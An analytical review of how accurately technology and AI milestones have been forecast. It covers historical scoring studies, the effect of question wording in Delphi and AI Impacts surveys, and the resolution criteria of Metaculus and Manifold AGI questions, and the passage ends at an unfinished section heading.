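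According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues had found a success rate of only 14 per cent for technology forecasts of 11 years or more. The forecasters of the 1990s may have been better, but they were also scored under much easier rules. Fye and colleagues required an event to happen near the predicted year. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if, by 2020, a tested prototype existed or someone was selling it or using it experimentally in any country. Their list includes a 1996 forecast that a cruise missile would be stealthy, although the US Air Force already had a stealthy cruise missile. They would count that forecast as correct, but under the rule Mullins used it would fail because the technology arrived too early.

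They also chose and edited the forecasts in ways that made them easier to score. They dropped statements such as "growing role of information" as too vague. If a forecaster had written that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they removed the qualifications and scored the statement that it would be available by 2020. This can lower the score of a forecaster who was right to be doubtful, or raise the score of one who had hardly committed to anything.

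The remaining forecasts were still vague. Kott and Perconti point out that a forecast of a technology could refer to a component, to a complete system that soldiers use, or to what the system lets them do. The scientists had to guess which of these the author meant, and they may have guessed differently from one another. When they rated the forecast that a tank or gun would operate unmanned, six gave it a 1, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0.

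The same forecasts received different accuracy scores depending on how accuracy was defined. The score was 0.76 for the average rating, 0.81 for the share of forecasts that were at least half true, and 0.89 for the share that pointed to a promising direction for research. A later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), gave the accuracy as "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". The third measure is hardly about accuracy, since a technology can be a promising subject of research for a century without arriving.

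A more serious omission, according to Kott and Perconti, is that they counted forecasts that failed but not important technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them. The other scoring studies share this limit, because a collection of forecasts can't show how often capabilities arrive that nobody had thought of.

### What did go with accuracy

In the Mullins study, forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for expert opinion. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. In chess, David Levy's trend line came closer to the date of the Deep Blue match than his own judgment did.

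The gap between 48 and 16 per cent is still weak evidence about the methods themselves. The trend forecasts came from three documents, and nearly all the expert forecasts came from one, Gordon and Helmer's. People can extend a numerical trend only if someone has been measuring the quantity, so trend forecasts tend to cover subjects that are already well defined and often change steadily. Forecasters turn to experts when no such numbers exist. The trend forecasts may have done better because of the method, the subject or the clearer target, and Mullins's data cannot separate these explanations.

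Fye and colleagues concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods at predicting when, because expert forecasts in their sample had the highest share of events that eventually happened. In Mullins's figures, however, only 19 of the 58 events that experts predicted had happened at any time (33 per cent), compared with 52 of 78 for numerical trends (67 per cent).

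Forecasts about computing did well in several samples. Albright's judges considered about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes this to the fact that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic machines were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for forecasts about technologies that gather and process information, and 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection.

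Economic forecasts were the least accurate in the Mullins study, with a success rate of 18 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for technology. Economists have much better definitions and statistics than technologists do, which suggests that a clear definition is not enough to make a forecast accurate. One clearly defined forecast was that Latin America's combined output would grow by 5.4 to 7.3 per cent a year from 1980 to 2000. The researchers calculated from World Bank figures that it grew by 2.3 per cent a year.

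That comparison is not quite fair to the economists, because a precise forecast is easier to refute. A forecast that Latin American economies would grow would have succeeded. A loose forecast allows more outcomes, so it can have a higher success rate while being less informative. This is another reason we can't tell which forecasters knew more by comparing the success rates of loose and precise forecasts.

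The evidence is mixed on whether longer forecasts succeed less often. Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts of up to ten years and 14 per cent for longer ones. Mullins found no such decline among long-range forecasts: 34 per cent of ten-year forecasts succeeded, 33 per cent of those of 11 to 20 years, and 36 per cent of those over 20 years. This is partly because the rule for success allows larger errors on longer forecasts, such as 3 years on a ten-year forecast and 9 years on a thirty-year one.

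Forecasts also become less accurate over longer periods when the questions have carefully defined answers. Philip Tetlock, who began collecting political forecasts in the 1980s, asked, for example, whether a country would deploy a nuclear weapon within ten or twenty-five years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where expertise had given no advantage even over shorter periods. Vague wording can't explain the decline, because Tetlock had chosen questions that people could settle without much argument.

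Mullins also tried to predict a forecast's accuracy from its method, subject, length and origin, and reported that no satisfactory model existed. But Mullins accepted only a model that explained about 80 per cent of the variation in timing errors, which is a high threshold for such varied data. An attribute could therefore have a considerable effect on accuracy even though no model met that threshold.

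Open Philanthropy has broader doubts about what these differences show. Nobody assigned forecasters at random to a method or a style of wording, so the comparisons cannot establish what caused success. Most of the forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because no one had planned to check their answers. And forecasts made by trained people today may not resemble those of 1964. Open Philanthropy commissioned the Mullins study but advises against drawing major conclusions from it. Experiments that give similar people differently worded questions avoid some of these problems.

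### Collections of predictions about AI

Researchers have collected forecasts of human-level AI but could not score most of them because the predicted dates had not yet passed. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala assembled 95 such predictions and reduced each to a single year to compare them. Over a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found little sign that experts' predictions differed from non-experts'.

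Forecasters who name a date about twenty years away, decade after decade, are probably not tracking real progress. But they were not all predicting the same thing. Some predicted a machine that could think like a person, and others predicted one that could do any human job. Recording each forecast only as a year hides that difference. The collected forecasts can show that forecasters had this habit, but not whether a shared definition would have changed it.

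Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, concludes that extreme optimism about AI was concentrated between 1956 and about 1973, and that people often exaggerate how common it was even then. After that, few experts said they expected human-level AI soon, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Simon and Newell's predictions are therefore a poor guide to what a typical AI researcher believed in 1985.

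## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

Researchers can study the effect of wording more directly by comparing many differently worded questions within one type of survey, or by randomly assigning people one of two versions of a question.

### Length and abstraction in Delphi surveys

In the Delphi method, a panel of experts anonymously answers the same questions over several rounds. After each round, the organisers show the panel a summary of the answers, and the experts can revise their own. Gordon and Helmer used this method for their 1964 forecasts.

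In 1971 Salancik, Wenger and Helfer studied how the length of a Delphi statement affected agreement about when the event it described would happen, using a survey about future applications of computers (described in Linstone and Turoff, *The Delphi Method*, 1975). They counted the words in each statement and measured agreement in bits, the unit of information theory. On such a measure, if panelists choose among eight periods, complete agreement scores 3 bits and an even spread scores 0.

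Agreement was highest for statements of 20 to 25 words and low for very short and very long ones. The length that produced the most agreement varied by reader. Extra words increased agreement about unfamiliar applications but reduced it for familiar ones. Experts agreed strongly about statements of moderate length, and more than non-experts did at any length, but they hardly agreed at all about long ones. A long statement usually adds conditions, and experts may have real disagreements about how much each condition would delay the event. Linstone and Turoff instead compare the experts' disagreement to scholars disputing minutiae.

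A much larger study, *Improving the question formulation in Delphi‐like surveys* (Markmann, Spickermann and colleagues, 2021), found instead that abstract or long questions drew less extreme answers, which also varied less between panelists. The study analysed about 32,000 observations. According to Steinbeis-SIBE, a German business school, these came from 33 Delphi studies with almost 2,000 experts in more than 50 countries.

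The two studies seem to conflict about long questions, which reduced agreement among the 1971 experts but also reduced variation in the later sample. The type of answer each study asked for may explain this. A panelist who is unsure what a question means can choose the middle of a rating scale, but a range of future years has no obvious middle.

### How vague wording can look like agreement

Suppose a survey asks two doctors how likely AI is to "take over radiology" by 2035. Each doctor thinks the phrase is equally likely to mean that AI will read most scans or that hospitals will employ no radiologists, so each answers with the average of the probabilities of those two outcomes.

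| Event by 2035 | First doctor | Second doctor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reads most scans | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Hospitals employ no radiologists | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| AI "takes over radiology" | 50% | 50% | None |

The doctors disagree by 30 points about each precise event but give the same answer to the vague question. Their answers to the vague question are also less extreme, as in Markmann's data, though that study does not show that averaging caused this.

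Vague wording can also exaggerate disagreement. If the first doctor thinks only of reading scans and the second only of employment, they will answer 90 and 40 per cent, a difference of 50 points.

Delphi feedback can make false agreement more likely. Linstone and Turoff report an experiment in which panelists moved towards the group's answer, at least temporarily. People who understood a question differently could therefore settle on one number without noticing the misunderstanding.

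Such a misunderstanding can also affect the scoring. When Grabbe and Pyke checked 90 Delphi forecasts about information processing, they found that advances had arrived sooner than the panelists expected. Most panelists worked in government laboratories, which may have been behind the rest of the field. But Linstone and Turoff suggest that the panelists and the scorers may have meant different things by the "availability" of a technology.

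The studies of statement length and abstraction measured how closely panelists agreed, not whether they were right, so a 22-word statement may lead panelists to agree closely on the wrong year.

### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has run three large surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported two later surveys, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

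All three surveys described full human-level performance in two ways and showed each version to different respondents. In the first, "high-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the second, "full automation of labor" is reached when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", again "better and more cheaply than human workers". In the later surveys, both versions included instructions to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human, such as being acceptable as a juror.

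Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average curve reached 50 per cent.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 difference was larger than the 44-year gap in forecasts between respondents who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America.

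The date for occupations is also later than the date for tasks, which is odd because occupations consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the groups were large (1,714 and 774 people in 2023), so chance differences between them are unlikely to explain the gap.

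If the two definitions describe the same event, the 2023 forecasts of 2047 and 2116 must be wrong by an average of at least 34.5 years, whatever the true date, because they are 69 years apart. This does not show which forecast is worse.

### Why similar definitions drew different answers

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they point out that the questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain some of the gap, but it could explain all 69 years only if respondents thought disruption very likely.

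Before the main question, the occupation version also asked respondents when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked them to name an occupation they expected to be among the last, so they already had a hard case in mind. Suppose there are ten hard occupations, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being automatable by 2060. The chance that all ten will be is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A respondent who thinks of one typical case might say 90 per cent, while one who considers all ten should say 35. The "every task" wording sets an equally demanding condition but does not prompt respondents to list the tasks.

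Some respondents may have thought about employers and laws when they saw the word "occupation", even though the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupation question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists reviewing the survey read it that way, hurried respondents could have too.

Many respondents probably had no settled opinion, and people who make up an answer on the spot rely on whatever the words suggest. Only 7.6 per cent told Grace and colleagues that they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the survey's respondents to those in a 2010 poll, who were more likely to support letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve.

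Definitions that differ more in meaning can produce dates that are closer together. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much easier standard than doing every task, yet the median answer was 2040 to 2050, only 11 to 21 years before the 2061 forecast from the 2016 survey. The comparison is rough because the two surveys questioned different people, but two nearly equivalent definitions in one survey produced a far larger gap.

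A definition can reduce the influence of the hardest cases by leaving them out. The definition in a 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), required machines to outperform the median paid worker on more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks, so respondents did not have to decide when a machine would master the rest. But vagueness was not the main reason the two AI Impacts questions got different answers, since both set the same standard of quality and cost. More precise wording would help only if it also led respondents to think about the same obstacles.

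### Asking for years or for probabilities

The AI Impacts surveys also used two formats to ask how the chance of a milestone having happened would rise over time. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought that chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half gave the chance of the milestone happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

In 2023 the first group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, while the second gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2057. Both groups had the same definition, so disagreement about what counts cannot explain the 17-year gap. The gap is larger than the widely reported 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. If everyone had received the first group's wording, the headline date would have been about 2040 instead of 2047.

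The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern. Alexander gives an example from 2016 about sorting unfamiliar images into classes. Respondents asked for a year gave 2020 as the date by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, while those asked for probabilities gave a 50 per cent chance by 2026. Respondents may take the periods named in a question as a guide to reasonable answers, so mentioning 50 years could make a distant date seem more normal. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

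In a third approach, the 2023 survey asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. At the same rate, the remaining distance would take a median of 19 years. The direct question about tasks gave 24 years, and the question about occupations gave 93.

### Surveys since 2023

The 2023 survey was still the most recent large expert survey of its kind in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. A smaller project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025. Its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so they had more time to think than most survey respondents do.

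One question that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its panel caused confusion. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would later say that each one best matched events. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as the scenario's probability. It corrected the report after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

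The two quantities can be very different. A forecaster who is certain that 23 per cent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario answers 23. So does one who sees a 23 per cent chance that all of them will choose it and a 77 per cent chance that none will, although only the second forecaster thinks a majority might choose it.

The scale on which people answer can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Grace and colleagues note that these respondents were members of the public, and that AI researchers may be less easily influenced.

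Researchers' views may have changed considerably since 2023. In a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

### Forecasts of narrow tasks

The AI Impacts surveys also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, 32 of them in 2016 and 39 in 2023. Many of the descriptions specified details that forecasters in the 1950s had left open. The main translation task, for example, required AI to translate most types of text in most popular languages as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, though it did not specify who would judge.

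Alexander scored the 32 tasks in 2023 and counted 11 as done in the table for the 2016 panel. The timing errors below are based on the median forecasts Alexander lists. These sometimes differ by a few years from those of Grace and colleagues, who averaged the respondents' curves.

| Task | Year done | Forecast in 2016 | Timing error | Forecast in 2022 | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 0 | 2027 | −8 |
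| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020.5 | +0.5 | 2025 | −4 |
| Write simple Python programs from examples | 2021 | 2026 | −5 | 2025 | −4 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2021 | 2026 | −5 | 2027 | −6 |
| Learn to sort long lists of numbers | 2022 | 2021 | +1 | 2027 | −5 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2022 | 2021 | +1 | 2026.5 | −4.5 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | −4 | 2027 | −5 |
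| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | −4 | 2032 | −10 |
| Explain a program's moves in a game | 2022 | 2026 | −4 | 2031 | −9 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2022 | 2026 | −4 | 2027 | −5 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 0 | 2025 | −2 |

The 2016 panel's forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 years and the 2022 panel's by 5.7 years, and every 2022 forecast was too late. Yet the tasks were worded the same way in both surveys, and the 2022 panel had six more years of evidence. Some of its errors were about tasks AI had already done, such as beating top poker players, which happened in 2019. ChatGPT could do five of the other tasks about three months after the survey, though the panel had expected them to take four to ten years.

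Alexander suspects that respondents give similar waiting times whenever someone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date shifted later by three years. Of the 32 medians from 2016, 15 were exactly 2026, which looks suspiciously round because it was ten years ahead. Those 15 include all six medians that were 4 or 5 years too late. If people say "about ten years" for any task of moderate difficulty, their accuracy depends mostly on when they are asked.

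Looking only at the 11 tasks that AI had done by 2023 also makes the 2016 panel's forecasts look better than they were, because AI had missed some of the predicted dates. The panel had expected AI to beat the best players of Angry Birds and StarCraft by 2020 and to fold laundry by mid-2021, but Alexander did not count any of these tasks as done. The StarCraft task had a fairly clear criterion, which was to win at least half the games.

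It is also hard to define when a task is "done". The surveys asked when a task would be feasible, which the 2023 version defined as within reach of a leading laboratory in less than a year if it chose to try. A laboratory might have been able to win at Angry Birds long before anyone chose to do it, just as the Wrights could fly but never entered the Grand Prix d'Aviation.

Even with clear descriptions, some doubt about the results remained. Alexander's table for the 2016 panel lists the speech and filmed-scene tasks as done, but the table for the 2022 panel does not. The average error of the 2022 panel is 5.7 years with or without them.

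Among the completed tasks, the loosely worded ones did not have unusually large forecast errors. Two of them, giving "good answers" to questions with no definite answer and giving explanations that satisfy a layperson, depend heavily on the judge's opinion. The 2016 panel missed each by 4 years, compared with 5 for the Python task, which was much easier to check. Eleven tasks are too few to reveal a modest effect. The surveys also did not give different people loose and precise versions of the same task, which would have directly tested whether precision improves accuracy.

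The translation forecast may have been nearly right. The median forecast in 2016 was 2023 or 2024, depending on how it is calculated, and by 2026 some researchers were claiming parity with non-professional translators in widely used languages.

The forecasts about mathematics were much worse, even though few milestones are defined more clearly than the solution of a named problem. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, according to Grace and colleagues, so they expected the solution no earlier than 2043. But OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, found by its AI agents, in September 2026, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The forecast was at least 17 years too late.

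Forecasters have done better over short periods on tests that already produce regular scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate after a year. These forecasters had recent scores to extrapolate from as well as clear questions, so the wording alone does not explain their accuracy. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked at a wider set of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it even more.

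## Live AI forecasts with written criteria

Forecasting platforms and tournaments have to settle their questions eventually, so question writers usually include resolution criteria. Even then, nobody may be able to settle the question, an incidental detail may settle it, or it may have a clear answer that forecasters get badly wrong. Better wording helps with the first two problems, but a clear question can still be hard to forecast.

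### Weakly general AI on Metaculus

About 1,800 people have forecast the answer to a question that opened on Metaculus in January 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). It concerns a single system that can do four things, each easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award
- score at least 90 per cent on a Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions that depend on working out what a pronoun refers to
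- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten such exams
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system also has to be unified. For example, the program that answers the exam questions must be able to explain its reasoning, or describe what is happening while it plays the game. Either a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that their system could pass settles the question. The question's author and two AI experts decide disputed cases.

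The median forecast fell from about 2050 in early 2020 to January 2026 in early 2023. It then moved later for much of 2025 and the first half of 2026, although AI models were improving quickly.

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the probability | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | | About 30 years |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | | About 3 years |
| 22 February 2025 | 2026 | 2025 to 2029 | 10 to 22 months |
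| 30 June 2025 | February 2027 | November 2025 to December 2029 | 19 months |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | | 24 months |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 13 months |

The passage of time explains much of the delay. In June 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25 per cent chance that the event would happen by 20 November 2025, a 50 per cent chance by 7 February 2027 and a 75 per cent chance by 4 December 2029. A year later it had not happened. If they had spread the probability evenly within each of those periods, they had given it about a 37 per cent chance of happening by then. Ruling out the dates that had passed, with no other news, would have moved the median to March 2029. The actual median in June 2026 was more than eight months earlier than that. So forecasters seem to have taken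 the year's other news as a mild sign that the event would come sooner, even though their median moved 16 months later.

The question may have stayed open because nobody runs the tests. The Loebner Prize ended in 2020, the year the question appeared, and a company has little to gain from showing that its newest model can explore an old video game within 100 hours. A statement from the developers would be enough, but they would have to care about the question.

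If a question resolves only when someone demonstrates a capability or vouches for it, a forecaster has to multiply two probabilities. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that a capable system will exist by the end of 2027, but sees only an even chance that anyone will then demonstrate it or vouch for it by that date. Their forecast for that date is 45 per cent, which puts their median after 2027. Another forecaster who expects every test to be run promptly, but gives the capability itself a 45 per cent chance, will submit the same number, so readers can't tell the two views apart from the published median.

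The requirement for a single unified system may also have delayed the milestone. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on a site where users bet mostly play money, one trader bet against the milestone because of that requirement and the game Montezuma's Revenge. The requirement rules out combining an exam program with a separate game-playing program. But *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would*, a critique of the question, describes a way to meet it without making a system more general. Somebody could train an existing language model such as GPT-5 further on exam questions, pronoun puzzles and the game. The same network would then do everything, as the wording requires, but the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks.

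*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the Turing test the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. It is also the least precise. Metaculus administrators had to interpret it from transcripts of old contests, in which judges had asked chatbots Winograd questions. GPT-4.5 has since beaten real people in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, but most interrogators made small talk, so the result doesn't clearly meet the criterion.

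The obstacles were probably the game, the Turing test and the lack of anyone with a reason to try them, though the forecasts alone can't show which mattered most. The exam is very unlikely to have been an obstacle, since OpenAI published its agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than two months after the last forecast in the table.

The Metaculus median then reversed direction, moving almost ten months earlier between 20 June and 26 July 2026, even though the criteria and the weak incentive to run the tests had not changed. The median for a stricter Metaculus question moved more than two years earlier in the same five weeks. Forecasters had presumably changed their minds about AI in general rather than about one Atari game.

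### The model car

The stricter question also requires a single system, but its tests are harder. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against well-informed judges who are trying to expose it, and assemble a model car from the instructions supplied to people. It must average at least 90 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, with no subject below 75 per cent. It must also solve 90 per cent of the programming problems in the APPS set at the first attempt. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market based on the question, can be settled by a demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the author and two AI experts.

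In October 2025 forecasters expected this milestone five years and eight months after the weaker one. By late July 2026 the gap had shrunk to three years and two months. Turing and the chess forecaster Don Wedding both overestimated how long a machine would take to get from an easy version of a milestone to a harder one, and Metaculus users may have been correcting a similar mistake.

Most of the gap probably comes from the car requirement. In a separate question about a long, informed and adversarial Turing test alone, Metaculus users gave a median date of May 2029, four years before the October 2025 median of June 2033 for the whole set of requirements. The other two tests are written exams of the kind that language models do well on. A system that could do every office job but could not handle small plastic parts would not qualify, however much it changed the economy. The robotics requirement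 therefore makes the forecast too late as a guide to when AI could threaten office jobs.

The same question may also be too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on whether its author will feel comfortable calling the qualifying system AGI. The author worried that a model unable to develop new capabilities for itself could meet all the criteria. Only seven traders took part, and they put the chance that the question was too weak at 76 per cent. This complaint and the one about robotics can both be right, because the criteria include manual skill, which some people consider irrelevant to AGI, and omit the ability to keep learning, which others consider essential.

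### Forecasts of AGI made in 2026

Some forecasters still don't define AGI at all. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with predictions for the following twelve months. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the ninth and last prediction in the October 2026 edition is simply "AGI 2027". The report also scores the previous year's predictions, and rated two of the ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Its rule that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them is sensible, but it doesn't help to score "AGI 2027", which has no conditions.

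| Forecast | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | Not defined | 2027 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI, June 2026 | An exam, a pronoun test, an Atari game and a Turing test | June 2028 |
| Metaculus, stricter question, June 2026 | Harder written tests, a two-hour Turing test and a model car | February 2033 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, spring 2026 | Beating a top-tenth expert at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 |

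The panel's definition leaves out physical work, yet the panel's median is about 17 years later than the median for the Metaculus question with the model car. The definition sets a much higher standard for other work, since the Metaculus tasks are supposed to be easy for a college-educated person. But the forecasters are also different people, so the table can't show how much of the 17-year gap comes from the difference in definitions.

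### Manifold's markets without criteria

Anyone can create a market on Manifold, and the creator is normally responsible for settling it. A user called RemNi created a series of markets on whether AGI would arrive before a given year, with years as far ahead as 2048. According to the description, AGI can theoretically perform "any intellectual task that a human being can", and involves reasoning, planning, learning quickly and learning from experience. RemNi had not yet found a satisfactory list of criteria when a trader asked how the markets would be settled, and planned to stay close to the general consensus. RemNi later deleted the account, and the site's moderators had to decide what would count as AGI in these markets.

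The discussion in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* shows how hard it was to choose a definition. A moderator considered two. One was an extreme Turing test, in which an AI expert would ask questions for hours and the human rivals would hold doctorates in science or engineering. The other was the "drop-in remote worker", a system that could replace someone who works from home. The moderator was betting heavily against AGI in these markets and expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy, so they favoured the Turing test, partly to avoid being accused of bias.

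Traders objected to both. One argued that a remote worker could do useful work without learning quickly or from experience, which the original description required. Another thought the first AGI would come from a company that trains its models not to deceive people, so a test that required pretending to be human would detect it a year or two late. The moderator believed everyone at least agreed that AGI would have to pass a hard Turing test. A trader replied that many people would fail such a test if the examiners suspected them of being machines.

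In November 2025 a moderator edited Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* to add a rule for resolving it to "no". If another market's resolution was that AGI had not arrived by the year in question, this one would also resolve to "no". If the other market's resolution was that AGI had arrived, the moderators would "dig into the nitty gritty", so they still had no set way to decide that it had.

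The other market's definition was unfinished too. The creator of Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* described it as a work in progress and warned people not to trade yet, but they traded anyway. In April 2025 the creator proposed counting AGI as achieved when employers hiring for almost any remote job preferred an AI. A week later the creator turned to a scale from a DeepMind paper, without choosing among its "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" levels. The creator was also betting in the market, but promised to explain the reasoning and to hand over the final decision if necessary. One trader sold a position and said people should not bet where the outcome depends on a judgment call.

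Doubts about the judge can change a price without any news about AI. When someone asked why the probability of AGI before 2027 had dropped in 2025, one trader suggested that people had realised the market's creator was gone and expected the moderators to be more conservative. Another blamed fading excitement about OpenAI's o3 model. Readers can't tell from the price which explanation is right.

For forecasts about the near future, the loose definition may have mattered little. The moderator who compared the two definitions said the choice hardly affected their own bets, because they thought AGI was unlikely within a few years under either one. In May 2026 the market put the chance of AGI before 2027 at 3 per cent. Six weeks later Metaculus users put the chance of weakly general AI by 11 November 2026 at 25 per cent, so they had a much easier milestone in mind or were much more optimistic.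 *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of the two sites, also suggests that their criteria may explain their different dates, and describes Manifold's wording as closer to what AGI means. More people wanted Manifold's question answered, although the Metaculus question is easier to settle.

Disputes like this also arise outside AI. In one market, people bet on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power. The rules counted him as out if he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* asks whether that would include missing a key meeting because he was stuck in a lift for half an hour. On the betting site Kalshi, a staff member decides such cases. Polymarket lets the owners of a cryptocurrency vote, and those who vote for the losing side lose some of their holdings.

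Question writers can avoid defining a capability by asking whether somebody will say it has been achieved. The Metaculus question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved to "no". In a 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Specialists gave this 9 per cent and superforecasters 1 per cent. These questions are easy to settle, but the answers depend partly on the speaker's standards and willingness to speak.

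### Scores from tournaments

Questions about test scores, prices and revenue seldom cause this much argument, so they are a better test of the forecasts. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, due between six months and more than six years later. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the other 42 were not due yet, so a question left out of the scoring was not necessarily badly written.

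The forecasts showed no sign of bias across all 69 questions together, but they erred in opposite directions on different topics. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks (standard tests of models' abilities) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that error.

The tournament's forecasts were only a little better than guessing, despite the prize money. Prieto scored them on a scale where zero means no better than spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. They averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's questions about quantities. About 70 per cent of the forecasts beat an even spread. Forecasts made about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those made less than a year ahead, and forecasts were no better on questions with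 more forecasters.

When forecasters were too optimistic, the outcome fell in the bottom tenth of their probability distribution more often than between the 10th percentile and the median. They were overconfident even with a clear question.

Some questions were also poor measures of AI progress. One set concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations rather than AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on research growth. So the choice of indicators may partly explain why forecasters underestimated benchmarks but overestimated computing power.

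### A gold medal at 2.3 per cent

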